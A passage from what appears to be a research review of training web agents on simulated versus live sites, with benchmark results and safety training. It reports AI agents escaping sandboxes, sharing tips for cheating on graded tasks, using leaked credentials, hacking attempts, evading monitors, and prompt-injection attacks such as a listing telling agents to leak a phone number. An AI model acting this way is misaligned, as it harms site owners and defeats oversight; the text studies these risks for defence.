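| Echoverse, Qwen3.5-9B | WebVoyager, hosted browser | 66.5% | 71.5% |
| Echoverse, Qwen3.5-9B | WebVoyager, ordinary browser | 50.9% | 55.6% |
| Echoverse, Qwen3.5-9B | Online-Mind2Web, hosted browser | 40.5% | 43.4% |
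| Echoverse, Qwen3.5-9B | Online-Mind2Web, ordinary browser | 29.5% | 37.2% |
| VeriEnv, Qwen3-4B | Online-Mind2Web, 220 tasks | 13.2% | 20.5% |
| VeriEnv, LLaMA-3.2-3B | Online-Mind2Web, 220 tasks | 11.4% | 24.5% |
| InfiniteWeb, UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Online-Mind2Web | 23.0% | 28.7% |

Every score rose, by between 3 and 13 points. The projects used different models and test conditions, so the table can't rank them.

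The Echoverse rows show how much the browser alone can affect scores. Many websites block or slow down visitors from data centres, where researchers usually run their agents. A hosted browser service removes most of these obstacles. It raised the untrained model's WebVoyager score by 15.6 points, about three times as much as training did. Comparing the untrained model in an ordinary browser with the trained one in a hosted browser would show a gain of over 20 points, most of it from the browser rather than training.

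On Online-Mind2Web, training raised the score by 7.7 points in the ordinary browser and 2.9 in the hosted one. With 300 tasks, a gain of 2.9 points is about nine tasks, and its standard error is about four points. The gain may be larger in the ordinary browser because the trained agent is better at finding another route when a page is blocked, or the two gains may differ by chance.

Chae and colleagues dropped 80 of the 300 tasks because the sites blocked automated visitors. This gives a cleaner measure of the agent's skill but a less accurate estimate of how often it would succeed for a user, who may still need those sites.

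### How far VeriEnv's gains reach

VeriEnv's LLaMA agent had the largest gain on live sites, but both VeriEnv agents started from very low scores. Chae and colleagues trained two small models on successful attempts from 97 cloned sites, leaving out any site that appeared in the tests. The models also improved on WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena, where Qwen3-4B rose from 7.88 to 13.94 per cent and LLaMA-3.2-3B from 3.03 to 12.73 per cent. LLaMA's gain is 9.70 points by these scores, though the paper gives it as 9.09 elsewhere.

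A model that succeeds 3 per cent of the time may be failing at basics, such as formatting actions correctly. Chae and colleagues think that successful attempts helped partly by giving the models consistent examples of reasoning and actions. Some of the gain may therefore have little to do with the clones' fidelity, and a stronger model that already has these basics might gain less.

On Online-Mind2Web, Qwen3-4B's success rate rose from 9.41 to 23.53 per cent on medium tasks but fell from 11.63 to 6.98 per cent on hard tasks. The fall probably amounts to only two tasks. The scores by difficulty also don't average to the published totals, so small differences between these scores deserve little weight.

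Chae and colleagues compared their VeriEnv clones with two existing collections of training data for web agents, with mixed results. Synatra turns website tutorials into recorded attempts, and the Agent Data Protocol (ADP) combines several datasets in one format. On Online-Mind2Web, the LLaMA model reached 24.09 per cent with ADP and 24.55 per cent with VeriEnv, a difference of one task. ADP had an advantage there because it includes data from Mind2Web, the benchmark's predecessor. On WebArena-Lite, where ADP had no such advantage, the model reached 9.09 per cent with ADP and 12.73 per cent with VeriEnv.

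Training Qwen3-4B on either collection lowered its WebArena-Lite score from 7.88 per cent, to 3.64 per cent with Synatra and 6.06 per cent with ADP. Chae and colleagues noticed that ADP's mixture of very different datasets made it harder for Qwen to reason coherently and write actions in the expected form. Extra training data can therefore make a web agent worse, even when the same data helps another model.

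### Habits that carry over to other software

Training on generated websites can also improve an agent's performance in other software, which suggests that it learns more than what websites look like. In InfiniteWeb, Zhang and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B with reinforcement learning on 600 tasks, all on generated websites, then tested it on the live web, desktop programs and phones. The model's score rose from 24.5 to 31.4 per cent on OSWorld, the desktop benchmark, and from 6.4 to 10.3 per cent on MobileWorld, the phone benchmark.

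To see what had changed, they looked for desktop tasks that the original model failed in every run and the trained model completed in every run. They found three differences:

- **Persistence.** Asked to switch a code editor to Arabic, the original model scrolled through a list of languages, did not see Arabic and gave up after five steps. The trained model typed the name, cleared the field and tried again until it found the option.
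- **Finishing.** Asked to install Spotify, the original model searched for it and declared the task done. The trained model pressed "Install", entered the password and waited for the installation to end.
- **Avoiding loops.** Asked to attach a file to an email, the original model did so in four steps, then spent the other eleven opening and closing the file window. The trained model stopped after five.

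The lodging task requires the same habits. An agent must persist through an awkward calendar and continue from "Reserve" to "Confirm" before stopping.

Zhang and colleagues chose examples where the trained model was clearly better, so the examples can't show how common these changes were, and they leave out any cases where training did harm. Across individual applications, success rose from 51.9 to 69.2 per cent in the image editor GIMP and from 22.9 to 36.9 per cent in the browser Chrome, but only from 11.7 to 12.8 per cent in spreadsheets and from 29.7 to 29.8 per cent in presentations. This would make sense if general habits transferred well and knowledge of a particular program did not, although some of these applications have few tasks.

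The OSWorld scores come from three runs with a standard deviation of about one point, so random variation in testing alone is unlikely to explain the gain. The original model's score has a similar spread, which suggests the researchers repeated the test but not the training. Sahu and Pandey found large differences between repeated training runs, so a second trained agent might have scored differently.

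InfiniteWeb's results suggest that close visual resemblance is less important, since a generated shop looks nothing like GIMP. Working controls probably matter more, because an agent can't learn to finish a purchase if the last button does nothing. Zhang and colleagues also trained an agent on websites generated by Claude Code, and attribute the improvement from their own sites to quality rather than quantity.

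### More sites or more attempts

Developers with a fixed budget can build more sites or collect more attempts on the sites they have. Pandya and colleagues tried both. When they increased the number of training attempts from 6,400 to about 20,000 on the same worlds, scores on the simulated sites kept rising. But on the live web, the WebVoyager score barely changed, from 54.8 to 55.6 per cent, and the Online-Mind2Web score fell from 40.1 to 37.2 per cent. The mix of worlds stayed the same, so it can't explain the result.

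Adding worlds worked better. The average score on simulated sites kept rising, and the WebVoyager score was highest with the full set of worlds. Pandya and colleagues conclude that an agent can learn only a limited amount of transferable skill from each world, and that further attempts in the same world mainly improve what the agent can already do. However, the fall on Online-Mind2Web is only about nine tasks if they ran all 300, so the evidence supports a plateau more strongly than a decline.

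In CUA-Gym, Wang and colleagues compared three sets of successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they used to train a smaller model by imitation:

| Set | Simulated sites | Attempts | Attempts per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 10 | 3,000 | 300 |
| Mid | 80 | 3,000 | about 38 |
| Broad | 80 | 6,000 | 75 |

Increasing the number of sites from 10 to 80, with the same number of attempts, brought what Wang and colleagues call a modest improvement on OSWorld-Verified. Doubling the attempts on the 80 sites brought a much larger one. They nevertheless say in their introduction that more sites bring gains that more attempts alone cannot recover. To test that claim, they would need a fourth set with 6,000 attempts on the original 10 sites, which would show how much the extra attempts help without the extra sites.

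The two projects' apparent disagreement about volume may arise because they measured different parts of the same curve. Echoverse's plateau began at an average of over 500 attempts per world, while CUA-Gym's doubling took each site from about 38 attempts to 75. An agent could learn much more from the second 38 attempts on a site than from the second 500. This explanation is uncertain because the models and tests also differed. CUA-Gym's test was on desktop software, so it does not measure transfer to live websites.

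Chae and colleagues also report that scores on WebArena and Online-Mind2Web generally rose as they added cloned sites. But each new site brought its own tasks and successful attempts, so variety and the amount of data increased together.

This suggests adding attempts while a site is new to the agent, then building another site once scores on unfamiliar software level off. Scores on the training sites are a poor guide to when that happens, because in Echoverse they kept rising after the live scores had stopped improving.

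### Training on copies instead of the real apps

In GUI-Genesis, Cao and colleagues report that agents trained on reconstructed WeChat mini-apps had a success rate 3.27 per cent higher, in relative terms, than agents trained on the live ones. On 149 held-out tasks in real apps, the agents trained on reconstructions completed 63 (42.28 per cent) and those trained on live apps completed 61 (40.94 per cent).

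They also tested each agent on reconstructions of the same 149 tasks, graded by code. The percentages convert to these numbers of tasks:

| Training | Solved in real apps | Solved in reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 55 | 58 |
| Real apps, model judge | 61 | 66 |
| Reconstructions, model judge | 62 | 71 |
| Reconstructions, code rewards | 63 | 73 |

The agent trained on reconstructions with code rewards solved 15 more tasks than the starting model in the reconstructions and 8 more in the real apps, so roughly half of its gain carried over. The agent trained on the real apps solved 8 more tasks than the starting model in the reconstructions and 6 more in the real apps.

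Cao and colleagues attribute the copies' advantage to more accurate rewards during training, because slow networks, unstable apps and mistaken model judges cause errors in the rewards from live apps.

Speed could be another advantage of the reconstructions. Attempts on them took less than half as long, which would help a developer with a limited budget. But Cao and colleagues say they kept the training procedure the same for all agents, and if that included the number of attempts, speed can't explain the difference in this experiment.

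Cao and colleagues found that real apps sometimes required extra steps because of pop-ups and loading screens. The agent trained on real apps had practised with these, yet it did no better on real apps than the agents that had not. Perhaps such practice matters little on short tasks. The tasks here took about 5.6 steps on average, after the researchers removed attempts longer than 20 steps. Or the practice may have helped, but the noisier rewards cancelled the benefit.

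A difference of two tasks is too small to show that training on copies is better. If the true success rates were 42.28 and 40.94 per cent, a test would need about 20,000 tasks per agent to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Comparing the agents task by task would reduce that number, but 149 tasks would still be far too few. It is safer to conclude that training on copies did about as well, at a much lower cost.

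Researchers could test the explanation with an open-source app whose server they control. They could train agents on the real app and on a copy, using code rewards and a model judge separately on each. If noisy rewards are the problem, code rewards should help the agent on the real app too. Adding artificial delays to the copy would test the effect of a slow network. Training for equal time as well as for equal numbers of attempts would show how much speed contributes. Each condition would need several training runs.

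### What live benchmarks leave out

WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web mostly test what a visitor can do without an account. Pandya and colleagues point out that no benchmark can give an agent real people's passwords or let it change a stranger's data. The tasks therefore tend to require finding a page and reading something from it. An agent could do well on them by finding the cheapest flat in Lisbon without showing that it could book one.

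This mismatch may hide some of the benefit of Echoverse. Its worlds mainly teach agents to work behind a login and change data, so Pandya and colleagues expected only a small gain on public sites. They tried to match a live test site more closely with EchoForge, a code-hosting world similar to GitHub. Adding it to an earlier set of training data raised the live GitHub score from 58.5 to 63.4 per cent. Those percentages fit 24 and 26 successes in 41 tasks, so this difference is also two tasks.

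Errors by model judges can also hide gains or create them. If a judge accepts a share $s$ of successes and a share $f$ of failures, an agent with a true success rate $p$ gets a measured score of

$$f + (s - f)\,p$$

Suppose the judge accepts 90 per cent of successes and 20 per cent of failures. If training raises the true success rate from 20 to 30 per cent, the measured score rises from 34 to 41 per cent, a gain of 7 points instead of 10. If training only makes the agent report success more confidently, so that the judge accepts 25 per cent of failures, the score rises from 34 to 38 per cent without any real improvement. This 4-point rise is larger than Echoverse's gain on Online-Mind2Web with the hosted browser.

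WebArena avoids some of these problems because researchers run its sites themselves, can inspect their data and can include tasks that change it. VeriEnv's results on WebArena are therefore better evidence about stateful tasks than its results on the live web. The LLaMA model's largest gain was in the content-management system, where its success rate rose from 2.86 to 17.14 per cent, or from one to six of 35 tasks. But an agent in WebArena doesn't face a real company's login checks, fraud controls or redesigned pages. To measure success on live services, researchers would need accounts on them and a way to confirm what the agent had changed.

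## Training on real sites and accounts

Developers can train agents on live websites, which avoids the question of whether skills learned on simulated sites transfer to real ones. A live lodging site, for example, has the pop-ups, slow pages and awkward calendars that builders of simulated sites often leave out. It also has current prices and page design, and developers don't have to build it.

Saving the expense of building environments is a weaker reason to train on live sites than it used to be. Chae and colleagues generated their clones for $3.60 each, so cloning all 127,645 websites in one large live collection would cost about $460,000. *MintAct* also points out that each live attempt ties up a live page, while thousands of its generated environments can run on the training cluster with no outside connection.

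Coverage is the better argument for training on real sites. Many clones of these sites would fail, and a coding agent would have to invent most of the data in the rest. A live site already has its own data, and its rules apply even when screenshots don't show them.

### Reinforcement learning on live websites

*WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent by reinforcement learning on live sites. Its training set combines ten existing collections of web tasks and contains 292,092 tasks on 127,645 sites, but the 20 most common sites account for about half of the tasks.

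GPT-4o wrote a rubric for each task, listing the facts that a correct attempt must establish. It also split some long tasks into easier ones. One task is to find an upcoming piano concert by a prizewinner of the Chopin Competition. Its rubric has nine facts in three groups, covering whether the concert qualifies, who the pianist is and where the concert takes place. GPT-4o made five easier tasks from it by dropping one or two groups at a time.

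The agent, based on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-VL-8B, works from screenshots. After each attempt, GPT-4o picks out the relevant screenshots and checks every fact in the rubric. The attempt earns a reward only if all the facts hold. Training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely and ignores failed attempts. It also skips steps that didn't change the screen, so the agent doesn't learn to repeat useless clicks.

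Bai and colleagues tested the agent on 1,167 tasks, each from a different website that was absent from training. Its success rate rose from 26.2 to 42.9 per cent. When they removed half of the subject areas from an earlier version of the training set, the best score fell from 34.5 to 31.0 per cent, which supports the argument for coverage. But the largest single gain, from 38.2 to 42.9 per cent, came from reducing the number of steps the agent could take in each training attempt, which developers could also do on simulated sites.

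The 42.9 per cent is the highest score the agent reached during training, so it slightly overstates the agent's performance. GPT-4o also appears to have graded both the training and the test. If so, an agent that had learned to satisfy GPT-4o would score higher on both. The experiment did not compare training on real sites with training on simulated ones. Cao and colleagues made such a comparison with WeChat mini-apps and found that training on copies worked about as well as training on the real apps.

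### Live pages and replicas in Microsoft's Fara models

Microsoft's *Fara-1.5* (2026) uses live sites for some tasks and simulated ones for others. A stronger agent built on GPT-5.4 attempts the tasks, with a second model simulating the user. The Fara models are then trained on recordings of these attempts. The live tasks start from web addresses in an index that Microsoft compiled for an earlier system. The simulated tasks run on six sandboxed replicas of services that require a login.

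The agent can send an email or book a flight on the replicas, but on a live site it would have to stop at the search results. Three verifiers check each recording before it enters the training data. One checks whether the result is correct, another whether the agent worked efficiently, and the third how the agent handled critical points, such as a payment that needs the user's consent.

This division of work uses the main strength of live sites, the variety of their public pages, and avoids most of the actions that could harm someone. Its benefit is harder to measure. Microsoft's earlier model, *Fara-7B* (2025), scored 38.4 per cent on WebTailBench, compared with 25.7 per cent for a computer-use model from OpenAI. Those scores depend on everything about how each company trained its model, so we can't tell from them how much live pages contributed.

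### What can go wrong on a live site

Developers can't reset a real lodging site after an attempt at the Lisbon booking. The site may charge a cancellation fee, and the host has already received a message about guests who don't exist.

An agent in training may also behave worse than the released product. OpenAI's October 2026 post *Securing our frontier model training environment* says that models in development may not yet have completed their safety training. Training such a model on live sites puts outsiders at risk.

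Agents from OpenAI took over a German wiki for software developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade before researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by agents. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents used it as a message board for tips on cheating in tasks that OpenAI was grading. They kept posting after the site's administrator began deleting their pages.

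Agents can also find information that its owner never meant to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites* describes an OpenAI agent that found login details exposed online and used them to get data from the US Census Bureau. OpenAI said the agent should not have used the login details and the data were not sensitive. An agent working in a real person's account would create a different privacy problem, because its screenshots would contain other people's messages and could end up in the training data.

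A site's rules may forbid what an agent does even when the information is public. Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI systems, found that agents on government websites sometimes violated explicit usage policies. In WebGym, Bai and colleagues tell their agent to go to another relevant site rather than solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep out automated visitors. This instruction doesn't cover a site's written terms.

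Training also puts load on sites. The WebGym system can complete 1,800 attempts in 30 minutes, or about 13 steps a second. If half of these steps went to the 20 most common sites, each would receive about 20 steps a minute, and a single step can load dozens of files. This load might be noticeable to a small shop, though hardly to a large one. Bai and colleagues found that sites blocked the agent more often as training went on, and stopped using the sites that blocked it. Over time, this leaves the agent practising mainly on sites that don't block it.

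Rewards on live sites usually depend on a model's judgement, which can be wrong. In one WebGym task, the agent had to name the food groups that a diet programme bans and explain why it bans each one. The agent gave only general reasons. GPT-4o accepted the answer when it was given only the task, but rejected it when it was also given the rubric. A person also rejected the answer. A rubric can't help a judge check something that doesn't appear on the screen, such as whether a host received a message.

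### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had misused live sites. The record is incomplete because OpenAI's review was still under way in October and outside researchers could see only the traces agents left in public. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw* (2026) reports that the company had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

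| Incident | Training or evaluation | What the agents were doing | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki, from May | Evaluation | Timed web-search tasks | OpenAI acknowledges it |
| Library and Archives Canada, May and June | Unclear | Looking for old divorce records | Not established |
| Education Department, June | Unclear | Looking up school statistics | Transluce points to OpenAI, which was investigating in September |
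| Australian Medicare portal, June | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI notified Australia |
| Census Bureau and SEC, summer | OpenAI gave no breakdown | Collecting public data | OpenAI confirms it |
| Hugging Face, July | Evaluation | A cybersecurity test | OpenAI confirms it |
| Public chatbot, 20 September | Training | Searching a stored copy of the web | OpenAI confirms it |

OpenAI's agents copied public information from the website of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, and shared it on an online forum, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*. OpenAI said that neither this nor the Census Bureau case was a breach. It confirmed that its models had accessed government sites "during training and evaluation", in Bloomberg's words, but did not say whether each case happened during training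 or evaluation.

Transluce's *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 200,000 requests that agents sent to the Education Department's civil rights website on 17 June, an average of more than two a second. The activity included a rudimentary, failed hacking attempt. The department found no effect on its website or databases.

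The requests closely match a question in DeepSearchQA, a public benchmark from Google, that asks which of four states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying. Cable and colleagues infer that the agents' task was to find obscure information, not to hack. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a label beginning with "oai", which suggests a link to OpenAI but doesn't prove one. It's unclear whether the agents were being trained or evaluated. The match with a benchmark question suggests evaluation, but developers also train agents on search questions.

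Cable and colleagues found 899 requests to Canada's national archives, 13 of which contained attempted attacks. They noted tactics similar to those in cases they had linked to OpenAI, but they do not confidently attribute the Canadian requests to the company. They found no instance in their data of agents gaining access to non-public information.

The Medicare case was more serious because the agent got in. Australia's prime minister said an OpenAI agent had entered a medical statistics portal without permission in June and got around its access restrictions, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*. OpenAI told the Australian authorities about the incident on 10 September. It said it had found no sign that the agent had accessed patient records.

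### The September training run

The clearest case from training happened in an environment that was supposed to be closed. On 20 September, an agent had to find information about a particular person from clues in a public blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. After its searches returned irrelevant results, the agent found a gap in the network restrictions, reached a public chatbot and sent it about 20 queries, some asking for help with the task.

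A monitoring system alerted a human reviewer, who acknowledged the message within three minutes. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not. Doan reports in *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access* that more than two hours passed before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI paused training and other work involving tools for its most capable models, and said it would not resume training the model involved.

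The agent in this run used a search tool and wrote code. The Education Department requests went directly to the service that supplies the site's data. Neither account describes an agent clicking through pages in a graphical browser. An agent that can only click and type has fewer ways to get past a network restriction, so the risk of training one may be lower than these incidents suggest. But it could still fill in a form on a wiki or use a password it had found.

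OpenAI resumed the training on 1 October, after 11 days. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI's most advanced models now train without access to the live internet. They can still use browsers and other software, but they see only stored web pages. OpenAI said it would continue this way until better safeguards justified broader access, but did not specify those safeguards.

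Before resuming advanced AI training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that the agents found ways out of sandboxes and onto the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed these weaknesses, and that agents could not trivially use any of the routes while hiding from its monitors.

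In an outside review reported on 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, also found that agents could have kept hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

### Do rewards teach agents to push past barriers?

One explanation for these incidents is that training rewarded agents for finishing tasks by any means. Suppose eight attempts at a task reach a page that requires a login. In seven of them, the agent stops and reports that it can't continue. In the eighth, it finds someone's password elsewhere, uses it and returns the right answer. If the verifier checks only the answer, the average reward is 0.125. The eighth attempt has an advantage of +0.875 and each of the others has −0.125, so training encourages using the password and discourages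 stopping.

WebGym's method trains the agent only on successful attempts, so the seven honest attempts would have no effect and the agent would learn only from the eighth. In practice, WebGym's agent has no password and is instructed to go elsewhere when it meets a CAPTCHA. But it still gets no reward for reporting that a site has denied it access. Bai and colleagues also drop sites that block the agent, so it gets little practice in accepting a refusal.

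Zhang and colleagues found that their trained agent kept looking for a language setting after the untrained one had given up. A user wants that persistence when a menu is confusing but not when a site has denied access, and a reward for completing the task doesn't distinguish between the two.

Transluce's observations fit this explanation. Exame's *Agentes da OpenAI acessaram sites do governo dos EUA sem autorização* (2026) reports that some agents looked for other routes to the data when the intended one failed. However, Transluce could see the agents' requests but not their reasoning or rewards. A model could also have learned these tactics from text about computer security, and used them because it was instructed to find an answer and had no clear instruction to stop.

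*OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions, pauses training, evaluation* reports that, according to OpenAI, the reward in the September run correctly penalized the behaviour. That reward therefore did not teach the agent to get past the restriction. The agent may have learned the habit earlier, in tasks that rewarded persistence. It may also have been trying something new, since reinforcement learning depends on agents trying different actions, and a penalty can discourage an action only after the agent has taken it.

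To test whether rewarding completion alone leads models to cross barriers, researchers could train several copies of one model on the same sandboxed tasks, some of which can't be completed without crossing a barrier. One copy would earn rewards for completion alone, another would also lose points for crossing a barrier, and a third would earn credit for stopping and saying why. A copy without this training would serve as a baseline. If the copy rewarded for completion alone crossed unfamiliar barriers much more often than the others, that would be good evidence that the reward was responsible. The 2026 incidents can't provide that evidence because the models, tasks and rewards all differed. The reproduction of the Hugging Face incident can't either, because it compared what agents believed during an attempt, not how earlier training had rewarded them.

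### Options between the live web and a closed copy

Developers can limit live access without giving it up entirely, or keep some real content while cutting the connection:

| Option | What the agent can still practise | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Searching and reading current pages | Load on sites, and changes that the filter misses |
| Cached pages | Reading real pages from the past | Missing or outdated pages |
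| Test accounts | Bookings, messages and settings | Effects on anyone without a test account |
| List of permitted sites | Whatever those sites allow | Harm to a permitted site |
| Owner's consent | Whatever the owner agrees to | Mistakes within the agreed limits |
| Automatic stopping | Everything, until an alarm | Harm before the alarm, or no alarm |

Read-only access can fail, as the German wiki case shows. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026), OpenAI's environment was meant to let agents read the internet without writing to it. A filter on the developer's side can only predict what each request will do, because the website's own code determines the effect. Even a perfect filter would block the final step of the Lisbon booking, since that step writes to the site.

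**Cached pages** remove the risk to sites as long as the network barrier holds. Kar and colleagues report that their best model, which trained on a mix of cached and generated sites, outperformed other open models of similar size on several web benchmarks. However, UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet*, relaying a report by TechCrunch, notes that nobody yet knows how well OpenAI's stored web will work compared with the real one. The September run also shows that gaps in a cache matter, because an agent that can't find the page it needs has a reason to look elsewhere. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping only tasks that an agent has completed with the network cut off, as Kar and colleagues do.

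Test accounts would let an agent practise real bookings without using a customer's account. For the Lisbon task, a developer would need to control both the guest's account and the host's, and list a flat that no real traveller could book. Otherwise, the agent's practice bookings would inconvenience a real host. Controlling both accounts would also improve the reward, because a program could check whether the booking had reached the host.

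**A list of permitted sites** limits where an agent can go but not what it does there. OpenAI restricted web requests to approved sites after the September run, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models After Agent Bypasses Internet*. A reviewer could easily have approved an old programming wiki or a government statistics page as harmless. Reviewing the 127,645 sites in WebGym at five minutes each would also take one person more than five years of full-time work.

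**Owners' consent** is more practical than one would expect from that number, because agreements with only 20 owners would cover about half of WebGym's tasks. An owner could limit requests, provide test accounts and report what the agent had changed. That report would let developers check the end state on a live site. Requiring consent would reduce coverage, however, because negotiating an agreement is least worthwhile for the thousands of small sites that make live training attractive.

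**Automatic stopping** can limit damage from any of these arrangements, but only if someone or something notices the problem. Fortune reported that OpenAI did not know its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week later. In the September run, the stop failed even though the alert worked. At WebGym's speed of 13 steps a second, agents would take over 2,000 steps in three minutes and about 95,000 in two hours, so a stop that depends on a person reading a message is too slow for a large training run.

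Complete isolation also has drawbacks. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that OpenAI still needs outside connections for some monitoring and testing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that separating data centres from the internet would essentially require research teams to work inside them. He doubted that the added security would justify the burden on a company that did this alone.

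Other developers have also begun to restrict access, though reports differ on how far Anthropic has gone. TechCentral.ie reports that Anthropic disabled live web access for internal evaluations, while *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access*, in The New Indian Express, says the company began restricting internet access for its newest models.

The division of work in Fara-1.5 is a reasonable compromise for computer-use agents. Live or cached pages can provide variety for tasks that only require reading, and replicas can provide practice in sending, booking and paying. To find out whether the agent could also complete a real booking, a developer could run a few supervised attempts on a consenting site, with test accounts on both sides.

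## Training agents to act safely inside simulated environments

On a replica of a website, an agent can pay the wrong person or delete a user's bookings without harming anyone. Developers can therefore let it make these mistakes, lower its reward each time, and train it to act safely in the same environments where it learns to book and pay.

### Turning safe conduct into checks

"Act safely" is too vague for a verifier. On the lodging site, it can be broken down into five kinds of conduct that a program can test:

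| Conduct | Training task | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore planted instructions | A listing tells AI assistants to send the host the user's phone number | The booking exists, and no message contains the number |
| Ask before paying or deleting | The user wants to approve the price first | The approval comes before the payment |
| Stay within the user's authority | The user permits one of two saved cards | The payment uses that card |
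| Avoid side effects | The account already has a booking in Porto | The Porto booking is unchanged |
| Stop when the task can't be done properly | The only free flat is over the budget | No new booking exists, and the reply explains why |

A verifier can check most safety requirements by comparing the database before and after the attempt. It is harder to check that the agent asked for approval before paying, because the final booking looks the same if it asked afterwards. The verifier has to read a log that records the order of events, and the environment needs a simulated user to answer the agent. That user should sometimes say no, or the agent could learn to ask and then pay regardless of the answer.

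*AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) includes several such checks in a set of 150 form-filling tasks. Each form has two fields that the agent must leave alone and two forbidden buttons, one that saves a draft and one that resets everything. Some tasks also require a review before submission. When the tasks run in a real browser, a program checks whether the submitted values are correct, the protected fields are unchanged, the forbidden buttons were left alone and any required review came first.

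### A planted instruction in the Lisbon listing

Suppose the description of flat 417 includes an instruction for AI assistants to send the host the user's phone number. The correct final state is the same as without the instruction. Flat 417 is booked from 10 to 12 March for two guests, the Porto booking is intact, and no message contains the phone number. The agent still has to use the page, which also has the price and the "Reserve" button.

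A reward for the booking alone would give full marks to an agent that also sent the phone number. A reward for safety alone would give full marks to an agent that refused to book anything. One way to penalize both mistakes is

$$r = T - \lambda H - \mu N$$

Here $T$ is 1 if the agent completes the task, $H$ is 1 if it takes the harmful action, and $N$ is 1 if it gives up on a task it could have completed safely. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the size of the two penalties. The table compares this rule with two simpler ones:

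| What the agent does | Booking only | Half for the booking, half for safety | $\lambda = 3$, $\mu = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books the flat and sends nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Books the flat and sends the number | 1 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Refuses to book | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

*CorrGRPO* (2026) trains agents that call tools, and its reward gives equal weight to finishing the user's task and defeating the attack. An agent that refuses the task therefore earns the same reward as one that finishes it but leaks the number. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) also adds a safety reward to a reward for meeting the user's legitimate requirements. If the whole request is harmful, a safe refusal earns the full reward for meeting requirements.

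A very large penalty for harm can teach the agent to refuse. If it always books the flat but obeys the planted instruction a fraction $h$ of the time, its average reward is $1 - \lambda h$, while refusing earns $-\mu$. Refusing therefore pays better when

$$h > \frac{1 + \mu}{\lambda}$$

With the weights in the table, that happens when the agent obeys more than half the time. With $\lambda = 10$ and no penalty for refusing, the threshold is 10 per cent, and an agent early in training could easily obey more often than that.

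Hashmi and colleagues use a simpler scale when they train against attacks. The agent earns 1 if it succeeds, 0 if it fails but avoids the action the attacker wanted, and −1 if it fails and takes that action.

Training also needs pages with legitimate instructions. A host may require guests to choose an arrival time before confirming a booking, and an agent that has learned to distrust every instruction on a page would never complete it.

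### When the only flat is over the budget

Suppose instead that flat 417 is the only two-bedroom flat free on those nights, at €184 in total, and the user's limit is €150. The agent should leave the bookings table unchanged and reply that the only suitable flat costs €184. Requiring the price in the reply distinguishes this agent from one that gave up at the home page, which would also leave the database unchanged.

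The builder can pair this task with one where the limit is €200 and the agent should book. An agent that always books passes only one of the two, and so does an agent that looks up the price but always stops. Only an agent that compares the price with the limit passes both.

### Planting attacks at scale

Google's Mirror Dimension, the closed synthetic web described earlier, lets the Chrome security team put attacks almost anywhere an agent might look, including visible text, images, the accessibility labels of page elements, and responses from tools that a site offers to agents. An attack can appear at any step of a task, so the team could test an agent that has just logged in or is about to pay.

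A security engineer can write and test a few dozen attacks a day by hand. According to Mediasat, the automated system generates more than 1,000 variants a day per engineer, over 30 times as many. These figures count attacks rather than weaknesses found, and a thousand rewordings of one trick would test an agent less thoroughly than fifty different tricks.

### Attacks that cross from a website to the desktop

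A planted instruction can do more damage if the agent also controls the user's computer. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) combines an OSWorld desktop with self-hosted copies of a forum, a chat service and a cloud-storage site. A forum comment might, for example, lead an agent to delete files on the desktop. The attacker can write only where ordinary users can, such as in comments, messages and shared files.

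The benchmark pairs each of nine harmless requests, such as installing a program, with each of 24 attack goals. Each pair has four versions, which makes 864 cases. Scripts check whether the attack achieved its goal, and a model judge checks whether the agent tried to carry it out. In the main test, the agent starts on the page with the planted text, so it can't pass by failing to find the page. Each case runs three times, and the attack counts as successful if it succeeds in any run.

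Attacks succeeded in 66.2 per cent of cases against GPT-4o, 42.9 per cent against the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 7.6 per cent against OpenAI's Operator. GPT-4o tried to carry out the attacker's goal in 92.5 per cent of cases, so some attacks failed only because the model was not capable enough to complete them.

Liao and colleagues also ran 50 cases end to end, with the agent starting from the beginning of the task. They first reported success rates of up to 50 per cent, then added newer models, one of which reached 83 per cent:

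| Agent | Attack succeeded | Never reached the planted text | Tried but failed to finish the attack | Ignored or detected it | Stopped by a built-in check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 5 of 50 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 33 |
| Operator, user approves everything | 21 of 50 | 11 | 2 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25 of 50 | 15 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
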